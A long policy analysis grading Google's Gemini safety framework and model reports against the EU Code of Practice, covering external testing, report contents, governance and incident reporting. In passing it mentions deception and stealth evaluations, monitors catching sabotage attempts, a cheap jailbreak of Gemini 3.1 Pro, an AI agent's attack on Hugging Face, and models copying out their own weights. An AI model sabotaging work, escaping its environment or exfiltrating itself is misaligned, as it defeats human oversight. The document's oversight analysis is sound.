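Google refers to the testers of Gemini 3 Pro only as "third party evaluator(s)", which leaves even their number unclear. A few weeks later, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test Google's models, including Gemini 3. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI, so it may have run the deception tests, but Google has not matched any of the three to a particular result. The UK AI Security Institute has tested Google's most capable models since November 2023, though the post does not specify whether Gemini 3 was one of them.

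Readers cannot judge the outside testers' independence or expertise without knowing who they are. For example, Google developed its cyber challenges with an unnamed outside company. If that company also ran the outside cyber tests, it would have been checking a method it had helped build.

Google does not say what access or how much time the testers of Gemini 3 Pro had, only that they worked on a similar earlier version. The best available comparison is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before the Code's duties applied. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators had at most "black-box" access, which meant they could send prompts and read answers but could not inspect the model's internal workings. Google turned off the safety filters and gave them a higher request limit than ordinary customers.

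Turning off the filters left the model's safety training in place, so refusals could still have hidden the model's capabilities. A helpful-only version would avoid this problem.

The longest continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three weeks and at most five, or roughly 15 to 25 business days. Even the evaluator with the most time may therefore have had fewer than the 20 the Code suggests. If Google gave the testers of Gemini 3 Pro the same terms, its compliance with this part of Appendix 3.5 would be doubtful.

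Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections titled "Independent External Safety Testing" for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, while the Gemini 3 Pro report used "External Safety Testing". The newer report also has a separate section on "other third parties", so Google may now distinguish evaluators who meet the Code's definition from its other partners.

The new heading does not show whether the evaluators were independent. A checker should look in these sections for the evaluators' names, the version they tested, their access to its reasoning, how many working days they had and any link to their own reports. For loss of control, the checker should look in the general section on outside testing and the alignment assessment. These details matter more for Argon than for earlier models because of its reported CBRN and cyber results.

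### Access after release

Google has three programmes that resemble parts of Measure 3.5, but none meets it fully.

The closest equivalent is the partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. Isaac and Larter write that Google will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports. Part of the research is on monitoring a model's chain of thought, so the institute may well see reasoning that ordinary users cannot. But this is a negotiated partnership with one organisation, and other evaluators cannot apply to join it.

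*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a more open kind of testing. Google worked with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons to test a model in a sealed computing environment. The evaluator supplies confidential questions, Google supplies the model, and cryptographic checks let both parties verify that Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. Previously, Google relied on contracts and on not logging prompts.

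This is a good way to protect test questions, and it could make outside results more credible because Google could not have trained the model on the questions. However, the pilot used a Gemini Flash Lite model, whereas Measure 3.5 covers the most capable version on the market. The pilot also used benchmarks, but an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour needs to change the questions in response to the answers, and the announcement does not describe that kind of testing.

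The Fairwind programme comes closest to offering a version of Argon with few safeguards, which Kovacs describes as guardrail-free. But its members use the model to protect systems, not to assess the model itself, and an expert on biological risk or manipulation would have no obvious grounds to qualify.

Google has not published criteria for evaluators who want access under Measure 3.5. The Gemini 3 Pro report says that Google chooses testers for their domain expertise and experience in evaluating models, but this gives other researchers no way to apply.

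### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of Google's competitors have recently given outsiders much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

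An evaluator embedded in a company can learn things that tests of a finished model cannot reveal, such as how staff use the model and how managers reached a decision. For example, Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google had relied on its published safety argument to approve a release, but an embedded evaluator could have asked the people involved.

These arrangements do not automatically satisfy the Code either. Measure 3.5 requires published criteria for applicants and access for each systemic risk, and a few chosen organisations may not cover every risk. But the arrangements go further than anything Google describes in version 3.1 or in its two posts about outside testers.

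### The case against wider access

Google could object that wider access makes its models less secure. Attackers would especially want a version without safeguards, and each additional account with access to it gives them another way in. The Code addresses much of this concern by letting evaluators work through an online interface, on Google's premises or on hardware Google supplies, so the weights can stay under Google's control. Google can also give fewer people access to the least protected version and impose stricter security on them.

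The objection is strongest for biology, where a single dangerous answer could cause harm. That is a reason to use a small, closely supervised group of evaluators rather than to grant an exemption from external assessment. For cyber, Google has already accepted some of this risk through Fairwind.

Confidentiality is a second concern, because a competitor could use detailed reasoning traces to train a rival model. Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets, and Google could make the same agreement a condition of access after release. Google could not use confidentiality to suppress unwelcome findings indefinitely, because the Code limits publication delays.

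The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research works with both OpenAI and Google, which suggests that companies draw on a small pool. An evaluator with several large clients depends less on any one of them, but may have too little time for each. For assessments before release, the Code makes an exception for companies that search for qualified evaluators and fail to find them, but the only flexibility in Measure 3.5 is the word "adequate". Google found testers for every specified risk in 2025, so it would need evidence of a real search before citing a shortage of evaluators. A public call for evaluators would provide that evidence and might also enlarge the pool.

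The grades below separate version 3.1 from what Google's reports and announcements show it has done.

| Requirement | Framework text | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5: Have outsiders test each specified risk before release | Partial: "where required or appropriate" | Shown for Gemini 3 Pro, except for persuasion and CBRN accidents; shown for Argon on CBRN, cyber and manipulation |
| Appendix 3.5: Use qualified, independent evaluators | Not shown | Partial: three named, but not matched to tests |
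| Appendix 3.5: Give them adequate access and time | Not shown | Not shown for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Appendix 3.5: Keep their tests private | Not shown | Partial: measures described for prompts, not answers |
| Measure 3.5: Give evaluators free access after release | Not shown | Partial: model sharing with one institute |
| Measure 3.5: Publish selection criteria | Not shown | Not shown |
| Measure 3.5: Protect evaluators from retaliation and long delays | Not shown | Not shown |
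| Appendix 4.5: Obtain outside security reviews if internal expertise is inadequate | Not shown; may not apply | Not shown; may not apply |
| Measure 1.1: Describe how other outside input affects decisions | Partial: Google "may engage" outsiders | Not applicable: concerns the text only |

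## Checking Google's model reports against the required contents

Commitment 7 of the EU Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the report's required contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. Measures 7.6 and 7.7 cover updates and delivery.

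The AI Office keeps the reports it receives confidential. The closest public documents are Google's "Frontier Safety Framework Report" on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and its "Safety & Security Report" on Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026. The newer title is close to the Code's own term, so Google may have written the Argon report with the Code in mind, but the AI Office's copy could still be different.

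### The checklist

- **7.1, description and behaviour:** a high-level account of the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies, training and data; how people use it; the versions on the market or in use; and how the signatory intends it to behave. Intended behaviour includes the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message.
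- **7.2, reasons for proceeding:** a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail; and how the signatory made the decision.
- **7.3, risks and mitigations:** how the signatory identified and modelled the risks; its estimates with and without safeguards; all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation; the evaluators' resources; the safety mitigations and their limits; the security mitigations; and plans for the next six months.
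- **7.4, external reports:** any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, with the reasons for choosing those evaluators or for having none.
- **7.5, the risk landscape:** anything about the model that materially changes how companies need to manage systemic risk, such as a much more efficient training method.

A signatory can refer to documents the AI Office already has instead of repeating them. Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain full results and its model cards are summaries, so a checker who doesn't find a model's architecture described in the safety report should look in the model card before recording a gap.

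The table compares the two reports. For Argon, it lists the headings in the first 92 pages, which show where to look for each item but not how fully Google covered it.

| Required item | Gemini 3 Pro (25 pages) | Gemini 4 Argon (at least 92 pages) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7.1:** Architecture, training, data | Only how Google trained the model's reasoning | Model training section | Possibly fuller |
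| **7.1:** Uses and versions | No list | Section on the Fairwind programme | New section |
| **7.1:** Intended behaviour | Rules on refusals, no system prompt | No heading | None visible |
| **7.2:** Case for accepting the risks | No CCL reached; a margin of unstated size | Conclusions for each misuse domain and for loss of control | More sections |
| **7.2:** Conditions that would undo it | Implied, not listed | "Key assumptions" for loss of control | New section |
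| **7.2:** How Google decided | One sentence | No heading | None visible |
| **7.3:** Evaluation results | All domains | All domains | Much longer |
| **7.3:** Random samples | Selected excerpts | No heading | None visible |
| **7.3:** Safety mitigations and limits | Under two pages, no limits | Mitigations chapter, plus tests of coverage and robustness | Much longer |
| **7.3:** Security mitigations | One paragraph | No heading | Less visible |
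| **7.3:** Next six months | Not covered | No heading | None visible |
| **7.4:** External reports | Google's own summaries | Sections on independent testing | Clearer labels |
| **7.5:** Risk landscape | Readability of the model's reasoning | Findings on automated AI research come closest | Different focus |

### Behaviour and reasons in the Gemini 3 Pro report

Google explains refusals better than any other part of the model's intended behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro should refuse to give concrete help with an attack, but it is allowed to give answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. On cyber topics, it may analyse published exploits. It may also answer general questions about offensive security if they name no specific target and the answer gives little uplift.

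The report does not contain the system prompt or explain how the model should rank conflicting instructions. That ranking matters because the refusal rules would offer much less protection if a business customer could override them with its own instruction.

Google says it proceeded because the model had reached no CCL, which made the risk acceptable under its framework. It adds that its judgement on each CCL includes a safety margin to account for the limits of its threat models and tests. The Code requires details of this margin, but Google does not give its size in any domain. Google describes the decision itself only by saying that the launch was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes".

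Google does not list the conditions that would undermine its case, but some are easy to infer. It considers the model unlikely to speed up AI research meaningfully so long as the model's RE-Bench scores remain low, and its reassurance about deceptive behaviour depends on the model being poor at stealth. Much higher RE-Bench scores or much better stealth would undermine the case. Google could largely meet this part of Measure 7.2 by collecting such statements in one place and saying what it would do if one stopped being true.

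Google also provides little comparison of risk with and without safeguards. For cyber, it states that its mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed", but does not estimate the risk before or after them.

### Why the samples must be random

Google publishes six excerpts of the model's reasoning, each from a different test of stealth, situational awareness or AI research. It chose them because they showed something interesting, such as the model noticing a wrong timestamp. In the only full reasoning transcript, the model answers a question about which animals swim better than they fly. The report has no samples from the CBRN, cyber or manipulation tests.

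To judge how the model usually behaves, or whether a test worked properly, a reader needs transcripts that the company did not pick. Selected excerpts are still useful, and the Code separately requires any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

Five samples per evaluation are still very few. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random samples is:

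1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour appears in 10 percent of transcripts, five samples have a 41 percent chance of including it. For a behaviour that appears in 1 percent, the chance is only 5 percent, and the AI Office would need about 300 samples to raise it to 95 percent. The Code lets the AI Office request more than five.

### What changed with Argon

The Argon report is more than three times as long. It spends about eleven pages on whether the model reached the manipulation CCL, five on the CBRN CCL and only two on the cyber CCL. Yet cyber was one of the two domains in which Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL.

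A sensible explanation is that a company that wants to release a model because it is below a level has to show that it is below. If the company instead treats the model as having reached the level, it can spend less effort on that question, but its case then depends on its safeguards. A checker should therefore weigh the cyber and CBRN findings together with the eight pages on testing the misuse safeguards, which follow the chapters on the three misuse domains.

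The most useful addition is a three-page section on the key assumptions behind the broad assessment of loss-of-control risks. These assumptions are close to what Measure 7.2 calls for, because the case weakens if one of them is false. A checker should see whether each assumption is specific enough for someone to notice when it fails. For example, "Monitors catch at least nine in ten sabotage attempts in our tests" would be specific enough, but "Our monitoring remains effective" would be too vague. The misuse chapters have no matching heading.

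The section on the Fairwind programme for cyber defenders relates to a different duty. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to describe each version in use and how the versions differ in safeguards and risk. Argon had at least two versions, since *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the defenders' version lacked the public version's cyber guardrails. The section should therefore specify which safeguards Google removed and whether those defenders kept their version after the public release.

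A description of Argon should also cover what the model can do in practice. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that it can produce up to 1 million tokens (word fragments) of output. That could let it work through a long task without stopping, which matters for both cyber attacks and AI research.

The new headings on outside testing are clearer, but Measure 7.4 calls for the testers' own reports where they are available. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in response to the Gemini 3 Pro report that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts at release, even if their more careful reports take longer. The Code allows those reports to come later, because Google could add them at the next update. It also lets evaluators control publication, so a missing link may be the evaluator's choice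 rather than Google's.

### What Google may keep for the AI Office

Measure 10.2 names only two things that a public summary of a Model Report must include: high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the mitigations. Google may keep most other items for the AI Office alone:

- the system prompt and the details of training and data
- the random samples and full transcripts
- the access, time and computing power that evaluators had
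- the Security Goal and the detailed security measures
- the plans for the next six months

In the AI Office's copy, only national security law justifies a redaction.

Google has good reason to keep CBRN transcripts and product plans secret, but it is harder to justify withholding its reasons for proceeding with a model. Readers who know a model's score but not why Google considered it good enough cannot assess the decision. If Google also published the conditions that would invalidate its justification, outside researchers could recognise when their findings undermined it. The Code does not clearly require publishing either the reasons or the conditions, though a "summarised version" of a report could reasonably be expected to include something about its main argument.

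### When Argon reached the market

Google has published safety documents late before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which critics said broke its public commitments. According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on them "inaccurate". Google then published a six-page card, and at least one AI governance expert called its safety information "meager". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

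That schedule would not meet the Code's requirements for a new model. The AI Act's test is whether the model is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and labelling it a "preview" does not affect the result.

With Argon, the public documents were much more prompt. Google opened access in two stages:

- **30 September:** Kavukcuoglu announced the model as "rolling out soon". Only a very limited group of testers had access, with a focus on cyber defence, and Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.
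- **13 October:** Kavukcuoglu announced general access. In the Gemini app, the model went to paying subscribers on the AI Pro and Ultra plans, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on the model two hours after the second announcement.

The October release very probably included the EU, since Google described the model as "now available for everyone". It is unclear whether any of the first defenders were in the EU. If one was, the date of placement on the market depends on what that defender did with the model. A company that used Argon to find flaws in its own systems, even free of charge, was using it in the ordinary sense. A contractor that only tested the model for Google would be a weaker example of use.

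Measure 7.7 requires Google to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Google may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and Google files an interim report without delay. Counting weekdays only, the deadlines are:

| Argon reached the EU market on | Report due | Latest date with the delay |
|---|---|---|
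| 30 September | 30 September | 21 October |
| 13 October | 13 October | 3 November |

The public report is dated 13 October, nine business days after the first announcement. If Google gave the AI Office its full report that day, it met the deadline under the later placement date without needing a delay. Under the earlier date, it would have needed to submit an interim report at the end of September with the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape.

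The delay applies to the report but not to the risk assessment behind it. If giving defenders access counted as placing the model on the market, Google had to complete its case by 30 September for releasing a version without cyber guardrails, even if it was still testing the safeguards for everyone else.

Under the earlier date, the October release could also have required an update, since going from a few vetted defenders to the general public is a material change in how people use a model. Google would have had to reassess the risks before the wider release if the change undermined its original case, for example because that case depended on trusting the first users.

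But a public report's date does not show when the AI Office received its copy. Google could have sent that copy weeks earlier, or used the delay and sent it later. Settling this requires knowing when Google delivered the copy and whether anyone in the EU had access before 13 October. Google could publish both facts without revealing anything sensitive.

### Updates and later versions

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, changes in how the model is used, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one.

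Whether new evidence undermines the case for releasing a model depends on what that case relied on. Outside testers defeated Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for less than $300, but Google had placed that model below the cyber CCL. If its case for release relied only on the model's limited abilities, proof that it could carry out complete attacks would undermine the case, but weak safeguards would not. Argon's case relies on its safeguards, so a cheap, general jailbreak would be a strong reason to update its report.

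A company can also change a model's risk without retraining it. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* that Google was adding task management and integrations with more than 40 apps to Gemini alongside Argon. A model that can act in someone's email and files has more ways to cause harm than one that can only answer questions. Google should check whether its Argon report still holds if it adds further integrations that the report did not cover.

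When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. For other causes, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The updated report must cover Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and include a changelog, and the signatory must give the AI Office access within five business days of the update being confirmed.

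Google must also submit a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, except for models that are unchanged, have an imminent successor or qualify as similarly safe. If the AI Office received the Argon report on 13 October 2026, the next is due by 13 April 2027.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a harder case. Its model card is dated 19 February 2026, so a report delivered that day would have needed an update by 19 August if the model was still among Google's most capable. Argon reached its first users six weeks after that deadline, too late for the exemption that applies when a more capable model will arrive in less than a month. Google could still have used one of the other two exemptions, most simply by leaving the model unchanged.

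Google DeepMind has published a full safety report for Gemini 3 Pro and a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July 2026, the Gemini 3 Pro report was still the only safety report it listed. This resembles Google's practice in 2025, when it planned one detailed report per model family and updated the model cards between reports.

The Code allows a single Model Report for several models if the risk assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro might qualify, especially if Google reused test results. But Google would then have to update the shared report for the newer model. A card that summarises the results against each CCL does not cover everything on the checklist.

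Google's commitment in the Gemini 3 Pro report to reassess later versions with meaningful new abilities also ends too early, because it lasts only "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model". The Code's duty to update a report when the report's justification no longer holds has no such end point. People may keep using an older Gemini model for years because it is cheaper, and a serious incident involving it could require an update long after Google has released a more capable one.

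The grades for Measures 7.1 to 7.5 apply to the public Gemini 3 Pro report. The Argon report could get better grades for the conditions and the limits of safeguards if its text covers the topics in its headings.

| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 7.1: Describe the model, its uses and its versions | Partial: mainly its abilities and tendencies |
| 7.1: Specify its intended behaviour | Partial: refusals only |
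| 7.2: Justify proceeding, with safety margins | Partial: no size for the margins |
| 7.2: State the conditions that would undo the case | Partial: implied, not listed |
| 7.2: Describe how the decision was made | Partial: one sentence, plus the role of outside tests |
| 7.3: Report evaluation results and methods | Shown, though some CBRN results only in words |
| 7.3: Provide five random samples per evaluation | Not shown |
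| 7.3: Compare risk with and without safeguards | Partial: one general statement on cyber |
| 7.3: Describe safety mitigations and their limits | Partial: no limits |
| 7.3: Describe the Security Goal and security mitigations | Partial: a list of measures, no goal |
| 7.3: Describe plans for the next six months | Not shown |
| 7.4: Provide external reports | Partial: Google's summaries only |
| 7.5: Report changes to the risk landscape | Partial: readability of reasoning |
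| 7.6: Keep the Model Report up to date | Not shown |
| 7.7: Deliver it by market placement | Not shown: no public delivery date |

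## Assigning responsibility, updating the framework and reporting incidents

Google must explain in its Model Report how it decided to go ahead with a model. Commitment 8 of the European Union's Code requires it to settle beforehand who in the company manages the risks and who checks their work. These people also help to keep the framework up to date and to report serious incidents, sometimes within two days.

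### The Code's four roles

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A signatory can spread them across its board, executives, operational teams and auditors as its structure requires. The measure also sets out one arrangement that earns a company the presumption that it has met the duty, provided the arrangement suits the risks its models pose:

| Role | Task | Who holds it under the presumed-met arrangement |
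|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Oversee the company's management of systemic risk | A board committee, or suitable independent councils or boards |
| **Ownership** | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers below them |
| **Support and monitoring** | Help and check the owners, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
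| **Assurance** | Tell the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The separation in the third row addresses a conflict of interest. A head of product who wants to launch a model on time has a reason to see its risks as small. The Code makes heads of product responsible for those risks anyway, because they control the work, but it adds an executive who is not responsible for launching the model.

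A company can divide responsibility differently without breaching the measure, but it then loses the presumption and has to show that its own division is clear. In either case, Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe that division.

### Google's governance section

Google added a three-sentence governance section in version 3.1. According to this section, Google has a comprehensive governance structure, with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and also has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures.

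Google's wording about responsibilities is very close to Measure 8.1, but Google only asserts that it has done what the measure requires, without saying who holds each responsibility. The frontierrisk reviewer notes that the section doesn't explain who makes each decision, how staff escalate a concern, who has the power to stop a release, or how Google settles disagreements between its teams. METR's example framework, by contrast, has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

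Version 3.1 partly specifies who can block a release, because the unnamed governance function can refuse to approve a model that has reached a CCL or TCL.

A model below every level needs no such approval, but version 3.1 does not make anyone responsible for deciding that a model is below them. Suppose Google's biologists cannot rule out that a new model has reached the CBRN CCL, while the product team considers the biologists' tests too cautious. If the biologists prevail, Google will probably treat the model as being at the CCL, which means a safety case and a formal approval, neither of which the model needs if the product team prevails. Whoever settles that disagreement may have more influence over the release than the governance function does.

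Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below every CCL, and its report on that model has the same gap. Google described the CBRN finding as a "holistic, expert-led decision" and wrote that "we deemed" the model acceptable for deployment. Neither phrase identifies who made the final judgement or who could have overruled it. For Gemini 4 Argon, a checker should look for a named body in the executive summary and the overview of the framework assessment.

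### The councils Google has named

Google was more specific in version 2.0, where it wrote that governance bodies would approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. It named three such bodies as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was implementing the framework.

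Even then, the release decision belonged to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body". So when Google dropped the councils' names in version 3.0, readers lost information about response plans and oversight, but not about who approves a release. Version 2.0 also allowed a response plan to pause deployment or further development until Google had adequate safeguards. Version 3.1's account of response plans does not mention this option.

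Two of the councils still appear on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI Principles and advises research and product teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from powerful future systems. The page mentions the framework but doesn't describe a role in it for either council.

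These bodies fit the Code's roles only loosely:

- **Support and monitoring:** King's post is the closest match, if she belongs to the company's executive management and does not also run research or product development.
- **Oversight:** The AGI Safety Council had part of this role under version 2.0. But Legg's title suggests a senior research position, which raises doubts about whether a council he leads is independent enough. Its other members might provide that independence, but the page does not name them.
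- **Assurance:** Neither council clearly fits, because advising project teams is different from telling a board whether the whole process works.

Both councils also belong to Google DeepMind, but version 3.1 refers to Google throughout. The decision may have moved to a company-wide body, which would explain why the councils' names no longer appear.

Its competitors have done so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared company frameworks with Commitment 8 in November 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions, which then went to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group made recommendations, the leadership accepted or rejected them, and a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. The institute found named bodies for Google only in version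 2.0 of the company's framework, although version 3.0 was already current.

Naming a decision-maker lets outsiders see who has the final say and question whether they should have it, though it does not guarantee a good decision. For example, outsiders could see that OpenAI's leadership had the power to overrule its safety advisers.

### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management bodies must monitor whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders explaining the framework to staff, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. Another example is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably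 believe that information to be true.

Version 3.1 covers none of this. The institute had already found no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation in version 3.0. These omissions are weak evidence of how Google treats its staff, because a company-wide policy could meet Measure 8.3 without appearing in the framework. Survey results or the policy itself would be better evidence.

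### Reviewing the framework

Google follows the Code much more closely on reviews than on governance:

| | Measure 1.3 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular review** | Every 12 months, counting from a model's placement on the market | At least once a year |
| **Early review** | If adequacy or adherence "has been or will be materially undermined" | If either "has been materially undermined" |
| **Adequacy check** | Whether the processes suit the risks, given current plans and those for the next 12 months | Whether the framework suits significant and severe risk |
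| **Adherence check** | Each instance of non-adherence, the reasons, and the measures needed to stay on track | "An assessment of our adherence" |
| **Remedies** | A plan if there is a risk of future non-adherence | Not mentioned |

In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only to review it. The new promise is weaker but still matches the Code, which does not require changes when a review finds none are needed.

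Gemini 4 Argon may have reached the highest CBRN and cyber levels in Google's framework, so Google can foresee that a later model will go beyond them. Under the Code, such a foreseeable change can be a reason to review the framework now. Google's own wording omits "or will be", so Google could wait until the new model exists.

Under the Code, a signatory also has grounds for an early review if serious incidents or near misses involving similar models suggest that its own risks are unacceptable. After the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, Google should therefore have asked whether its own test environments could contain its agents. Google may have carried out a review after the attack or after Argon's results, but the Code does not require it to publish one.

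The other important gap is in the adherence check. Google lists its "record of adherence" as a source for reviews, so it presumably keeps some record. But if it finished a required test two days after releasing a model, a reviewer under version 3.1 could still conclude that adherence had been good overall. The Code would require the reviewer to record the late test and the reason for it, such as a shortage of computing time. If it could happen again, Google would also need a plan to prevent it.

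Without such a list, neither Google nor the AI Office could easily tell an isolated failure from a pattern. But the list could give the regulator evidence against Google, which might discourage staff from writing failures down. Google could reduce that risk by rewarding staff who report failures early, which would also help with Measure 8.3.

Google is also vague about approval. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to explain how the company determines that an update is "confirmed", meaning that the update has received the necessary internal approvals. Google writes that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review updates and assessments, but doesn't say whether those bodies must approve them. This matters because a company has five business days from confirmation to give the AI Office access. Google published version 3.1 on Friday 17 April 2026, so if it had confirmed the text by then,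 the deadline was 24 April at the latest.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
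| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. Indirect involvement counts, as does a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed. If Google learned on 2 November that a Gemini agent had probably helped to disable a power network permanently, its first report would be due by 4 November. That leaves little time to decide who is in charge of the response, which is one reason to name the risk owners in advance.

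The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause analysis can follow later. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

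The closest Google's framework comes to the Code's incident-reporting duty is its aim to inform governments when a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The information may include test results and mitigation plans. Google sets no deadline for sharing it.

Google's disclosure clause covers warnings about what a model could do, based mainly on tests, which give authorities a chance to prepare. Incident reports cover harm that has already happened and help authorities limit the damage and prevent a repeat. Either can be required without the other. If a Gemini model below every CCL gave medical advice that led to a death, Google would have ten days to report it under the Code, but the disclosure clause would not apply. If tests showed that an unreleased model could cause severe harm and Google had no adequate safeguards, the clause would apply even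 though nobody had been hurt.

Google's framework mentions the "reporting of incidents" in its passage on monitoring after release. This suggests Google has a reporting process, but the framework does not describe who receives the reports or how quickly. The Code also covers harms outside Google's four domains and requires signatories to look beyond their own systems, for example at police and media reports, and to tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

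Incident reports to the AI Office are not public, and Google may have had no serious incident to report, so the grades for Commitment 9 cover only Google's published procedures. Commitment 1 as a whole gets "partial", partly because the framework has no forecasts of when models will reach higher levels.

| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1.1: Describe who is responsible for systemic risk | Partial: says that roles exist, not who holds them |
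| 1.1: Describe how the framework is updated and confirmed | Partial: no clear approval step |
| 1.3: Review the framework every 12 months | Stated |
| 1.3: Review it early when there are grounds to | Partial: existing problems, not foreseeable ones |
| 1.3: Check adequacy | Partial: no commitment to look 12 months ahead |
| 1.3: Check adherence, record failures and plan remedies | Partial: a general check only |
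| 1.4: Give the AI Office the framework within five business days | Not shown |
| 8.1: Define responsibilities across the company | Partial: asserted, with no named roles |
| 8.2: Allocate appropriate resources | Not shown |
| 8.3: Promote a healthy risk culture | Not shown |
| 9.1: Find and track serious incidents | Partial: monitoring within Google's own domains |
| 9.2: Document and report the required information | Not shown |
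| 9.3: Meet the reporting deadlines | Not shown |
| 9.4: Keep incident records for five years | Not shown |
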